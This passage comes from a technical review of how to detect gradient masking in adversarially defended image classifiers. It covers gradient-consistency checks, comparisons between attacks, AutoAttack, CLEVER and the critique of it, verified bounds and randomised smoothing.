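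Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, computed a related ratio for CIFAR-10 networks, dividing the error in the first-order prediction of the top logit by the logit's true value after the change. For changes of eight gray levels, the ratio was 0.43 for a network trained on PGD examples, 3.9 for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 11.3 for a network trained on single steps of 16 gray levels.

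The test only covers the distances and directions that were tried. If the model rounds its input, the predicted and measured changes are both zero for steps smaller than the rounding interval, so the gradient looks perfect. Changing one pixel at a time also doesn't show how the effects combine when an attack changes every pixel.

### Gradients at shifted inputs

If a gradient is stable, an invisible change to the image should barely change the gradient's direction. Jiang and Chen's consistency measure is the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradients at five copies of it, each with every pixel value randomly changed by up to one gray level. Computing it takes six backward passes per image. In their test on 200 ImageNet photographs, eight ordinary classifiers scored between 0.36 (Swin-B) and 0.90 (ViT-B/16). ResNet-50 scored 0.64, which corresponds to an angle of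 about 50 degrees. Three adversarially trained models scored between 0.98 and 1.00. Scores varied by about 0.02 between runs, so smaller differences mean little.

A low score is a reason not to read much into a single gradient map. A high score applies only to the distance tested. After catastrophic overfitting, for example, the loss can rise steadily for a few gray levels and then fall, so the test is worth repeating with shifts as large as the budget. The gradient's length also needs checking, because the cosine is undefined when the gradient is zero.

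Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated two such checks as part of a set of six warning signs. One gives a warning if the gradient is zero or the program can't compute it, as happened with defensive distillation. The other measures the loss at 100 random points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 and gives a warning if it changes by 10% or more on average. For a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is less than 0.005 gray levels per pixel value, so only an extremely jagged or random loss fails. A defence that transformed its input at random and k-winners-take-all, which had a very noisy loss, both failed this check on all ten images tested.

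### Comparing attacks

An attacker with more information or more freedom can always ignore the extra, so a stronger position should never give worse results. Athalye and colleagues turned this into a list of warning signs in 2018, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) expanded it into a checklist:

| Comparison | Expected result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One step and many steps | Many steps fool more images | Both can fail for the same reason |
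| Gradients and outputs alone | Gradients fool more images | Random defences also weaken attacks that use outputs alone |
| The model's own gradients and a substitute's | The model's own gradients do better | A poor substitute makes any model pass |
| Gradients and random sampling | Random sampling finds nothing new | Random points rarely hit small regions |
| Small and large budgets | Accuracy falls to zero | The attack may still be weak at small budgets |

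The number of steps is the easiest to test. The checklist recommends doubling it and confirming that the attack doesn't fool more images. One defence, which trains several networks to give different outputs, had been tested with only ten steps of PGD. Pintor and colleagues measured its robust accuracy as 48% with ten steps and 0% with 100.

An attack can also stop improving because its objective is poor. When *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) increased PGD from 20 to 1,000 steps, the accuracy of its CIFAR-10 network fell only from 80.7% to 78.2%. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced it to 71.8% with 100 steps.

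Averages aren't enough when comparing a gradient attack with attacks that don't use the model's gradients. The checklist advises looking for individual images on which a gradient-free attack succeeds and the gradient attack fails, since these show what the gradient attack is missing. Gradient-free attacks can be slow, and some need more than 100,000 runs of the classifier per image. If a defence hides or coarsens its scores, an attack that uses only labels still works but needs more runs. A good substitute model is as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same network without the defence. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) used comparisons of this kind to conclude that two earlier defences, CAAA and SODEF, masked their gradients.

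The budget test is justified because an attacker who can move every pixel value by half its range can turn any image into the same plain gray picture, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy should be zero.

A test may fail because of the attack rather than the model. Pintor and colleagues attacked six published robust models with no limit on the size of the change, and for each model the attacks failed on at least two of ten images. On one of these, a CIFAR-10 model that Carmon and colleagues had trained with extra unlabelled images, the attacks failed on three or four images. When Gomes attacked the same model with a plainer version of PGD, also with no limit, its accuracy fell to zero.

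Programming errors have a similar effect. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries returned the last image it produced, even when that image failed to fool the model and an earlier one had succeeded. In their test of the defence with random transformations, this happened on 33% of images.

### Why passing every test isn't proof

These comparisons are all between attacks, so if every attack tried is weak against a model, the results can follow the expected order even though the model is easy to fool. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls its own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and says that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy it.

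Gomes's results include a near example, Feature Scatter, a form of adversarial training that perturbs training images without using their labels. With perturbations of up to eight gray levels, its accuracy was 71.5% under a single gradient step, 67.5% under PGD and 67.0% under SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from the outputs. With no limit on perturbation size, PGD reduced it to zero. The only violation was that SPSA lowered accuracy by half a percentage point more than PGD, which is too small a difference to mean much. But AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 39%.

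Some papers have nonetheless treated the tests as proof. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) found that attacks with more steps did better, that gradient-based attacks beat gradient-free ones, and that accuracy fell to zero when large perturbations were allowed. It concluded that these tests "confirm that the model is truly robust". *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* plotted the loss over a plane through the image, defined by the sign of the gradient and one direction at right angles to it. It took the smooth surface as evidence against masking, although the plot covers only two dimensions and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

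*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) avoids part of the problem by testing the attack on a task with a known answer. It keeps the model's features but replaces the last layer with a new two-class classifier, built so that an adversarial example is certain to exist within the budget. An attack that can't find it is too weak for this model. The test also runs a random search, because an attack's success means little if random points succeed too. Because the test replaces the last layer, it can't detect a fault in the original one, such as badly scaled logits.

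### Grading masking on a scale

Gomes argued that masking is a matter of degree, and looked for a number that would measure it more cheaply than a strong attack. The two best candidates were the cosine between the perturbations from a single gradient step and from ten-step PGD, and the average cosine between PGD's perturbations at successive steps. The table gives the first of these for a budget of eight gray levels:

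| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy, single step | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |
| Single-step training, collapsed | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 |
| Geometry-aware training | 66.5% | 58.5% | 0.68 |
| PGD training | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 |

The cosine picks out Feature Scatter, which the comparisons between attacks nearly missed. Nine published defences that Gomes considered unmasked scored between 0.65 and 0.77. But the ordinary network scores as low as the collapsed one, though nobody designed or trained it to resist attack. The cosine measures how far the first gradient's direction stays useful, and that distance is short in both networks. Gomes accepts that scores depend on the architecture and have to be compared with those of a reliable robust model.

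Gomes judged the measures largely by how well they tracked the gap in accuracy between a single step and a stronger attack. The cosine tracks this gap partly by construction, because it compares the directions of a single step and PGD. It also fails to flag the geometry-aware network, although a 2021 evaluation exposed subtle masking in that method by rescaling the logits. That network kept 66.5% accuracy under PGD, eight points more than under AutoAttack. If PGD goes in the wrong direction, a single step can still agree with it closely.

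### Attack ensembles and newer tools

AutoAttack runs two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It also runs FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein mix attacks because some classifiers defeat one attack completely but not the others, and because two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images.

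Pintor and colleagues' tests on 100 images per defence illustrate the first reason. They also show what an attack adapted to the defence can add:

| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, DLR | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Random transformations | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 35% | 28% | 9% |

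For the first two defences, one objective fails badly and the other works. For the last two, both objectives leave accuracy too high because neither averages over the noise. RobustBench now displays a warning if Square Attack finds more adversarial examples than the gradient attacks do, but this check works only if Square Attack's random search is strong enough to find them.

It is less clear whether software can adapt attacks to a defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences whose creators had already tried adapted attacks, and concluded that no automatic procedure can replace tuning by hand. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a program that searches over combinations of known attack techniques. On 10 of 24 defences it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples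 than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it was about as strong or stronger. Software can therefore do some of the adapting, but a search over known techniques won't produce a new one.

Talluri's AUTO-ART (2026) screens models before attacking them, to save computation. One of its measures, the Robustness Diagnostic Index, compares the distances between classes with the distances within them in the network's last layer of features. On ten RobustBench models, the index took about 12 seconds of processor time per model, compared with 360 for AutoAttack, and ranked the models much as AutoAttack did (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.82). Talluri notes that the researchers who proposed the index in 2025 tested it only on convolutional networks.

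AUTO-ART's main test for masking is weaker. It computes the average length of the loss gradient and flags a model if this exceeds 0.1. A defensively distilled model would pass easily, because its gradients are almost zero. The two models the test flagged were the least robust of the ten, and less robust models tend to have larger gradients anyway. One was Wong and colleagues' single-step network, in which Gomes had found no sign of masking. Talluri also chose the threshold to catch at least 92% of 12 known cases, so the detection rate on those cases isn't an independent test.

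Attacks keep improving. Talluri reports that Guo and colleagues found a form of masking in which the gradient of one term in the loss overwhelms that of the other. Their attack, which separates the terms, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

### The largest gradient in the neighbourhood

Even an exact gradient describes only one point. How far the output can change within a budget depends on the gradients throughout the region the budget allows.

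Let $m$ be the difference between the correct logit and another logit. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, start from the mean value theorem. It says that for any change $\delta$ there is a point on the line between $x$ and $x + \delta$ where the gradient gives the change in $m$ exactly. With $0 \le s \le 1$,

$$m(x+\delta) = m(x) + \nabla m(x + s\delta) \cdot \delta \;\ge\; m(x) - G\,\|\delta\|$$

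where $G$ is the largest gradient length within a distance $R$ of the image. The other class therefore can't overtake the correct one within a distance of

$$\min\left(\frac{m(x)}{G},\ R\right)$$

$G$ must be at least the length of the gradient at the image, but it may be larger. Suppose $m$ is 2 and its gradient at the image has length 4. The local estimate of the distance to the boundary is then 2/4 = 0.5. If the gradient reaches a length of 10 somewhere within that distance, the guarantee covers only a distance of 2/10 = 0.2. The true distance could be anything from 0.2 upwards, because the steep spot may not be on the way to the boundary.

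CLEVER estimates $G$ by computing gradients at many random points near the image, taking the largest from each batch and fitting an extreme value distribution to these maxima. For a DenseNet trained on ImageNet, Weng and colleagues used 200 batches of 1,024 points, or about 205,000 gradients per image and target class. With the runner-up class as the target, the average CLEVER score was 0.142, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average distance of 0.206. For a small CIFAR-10 network with the least likely class as the target, the average score was 0.057 and the attack needed 0.310. Both average scores are below the attack distances, as expected of a valid lower bound, but this doesn't prove that CLEVER gives one.

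Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". If the model rounds its input to 255 levels, almost every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER rates the model as highly robust. CLEVER's formula requires a function without jumps, but replacing each jump with a very narrow, steep ramp meets that requirement and barely changes the result, because random points almost never land on a ramp. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic can have the same effect, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

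Weng and colleagues replied that a user who knows about the rounding can apply BPDA. When they did this for a DenseNet with 3-bit rounding added, the score for the runner-up fell from 0.142 to 0.102, so the rounding no longer made the network look more robust. With JPEG compression, the score was 0.115. BPDA answers the objection for a step that someone has deliberately put in front of the network, but it doesn't help if training has produced steep, narrow ramps that nobody knows about. Goodfellow had already conceded that CLEVER might work for users who know why the gradient disappears and can fix it.

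### Proven bounds

A proof replaces the sampled maximum with an upper limit that holds at every point in the region. The simplest method finds the most that each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs and multiplies these factors together. The resulting limit is always valid but can be far too high. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 2 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 2. Each layer can double a distance, so the limit for the pair is 4, but the two layers cancel out and the true factor is 1. With ten such pairs in a row, the true factor is still 1 but the limit is about a million, which makes the guaranteed safe distance about a million times too short.

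Exact methods avoid this looseness but require a lot of computation. Weng and colleagues wrote in 2018 that verifying one input on a network with a few hundred neurons could take hours. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reported in 2019 that many provable methods worked only on networks designed for them, and that the best defences without proofs often had much higher estimated robustness. Tools have improved since then, but AUTO-ART still uses its exact verifier, alpha-CROWN, only on networks with fewer than a million parameters. Verifiers can also have bugs, and Talluri reports that a benchmark called SoundnessBench revealed some in three established ones.

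Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size. It classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common label and calculates a distance within which that label will almost certainly stay the same. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that these distances are typically smaller than changes people can't see, and that the method needs a lot of computation. The guarantee applies only to the vote over noisy copies, so the original network, run once on the image, may still change its label within that distance.
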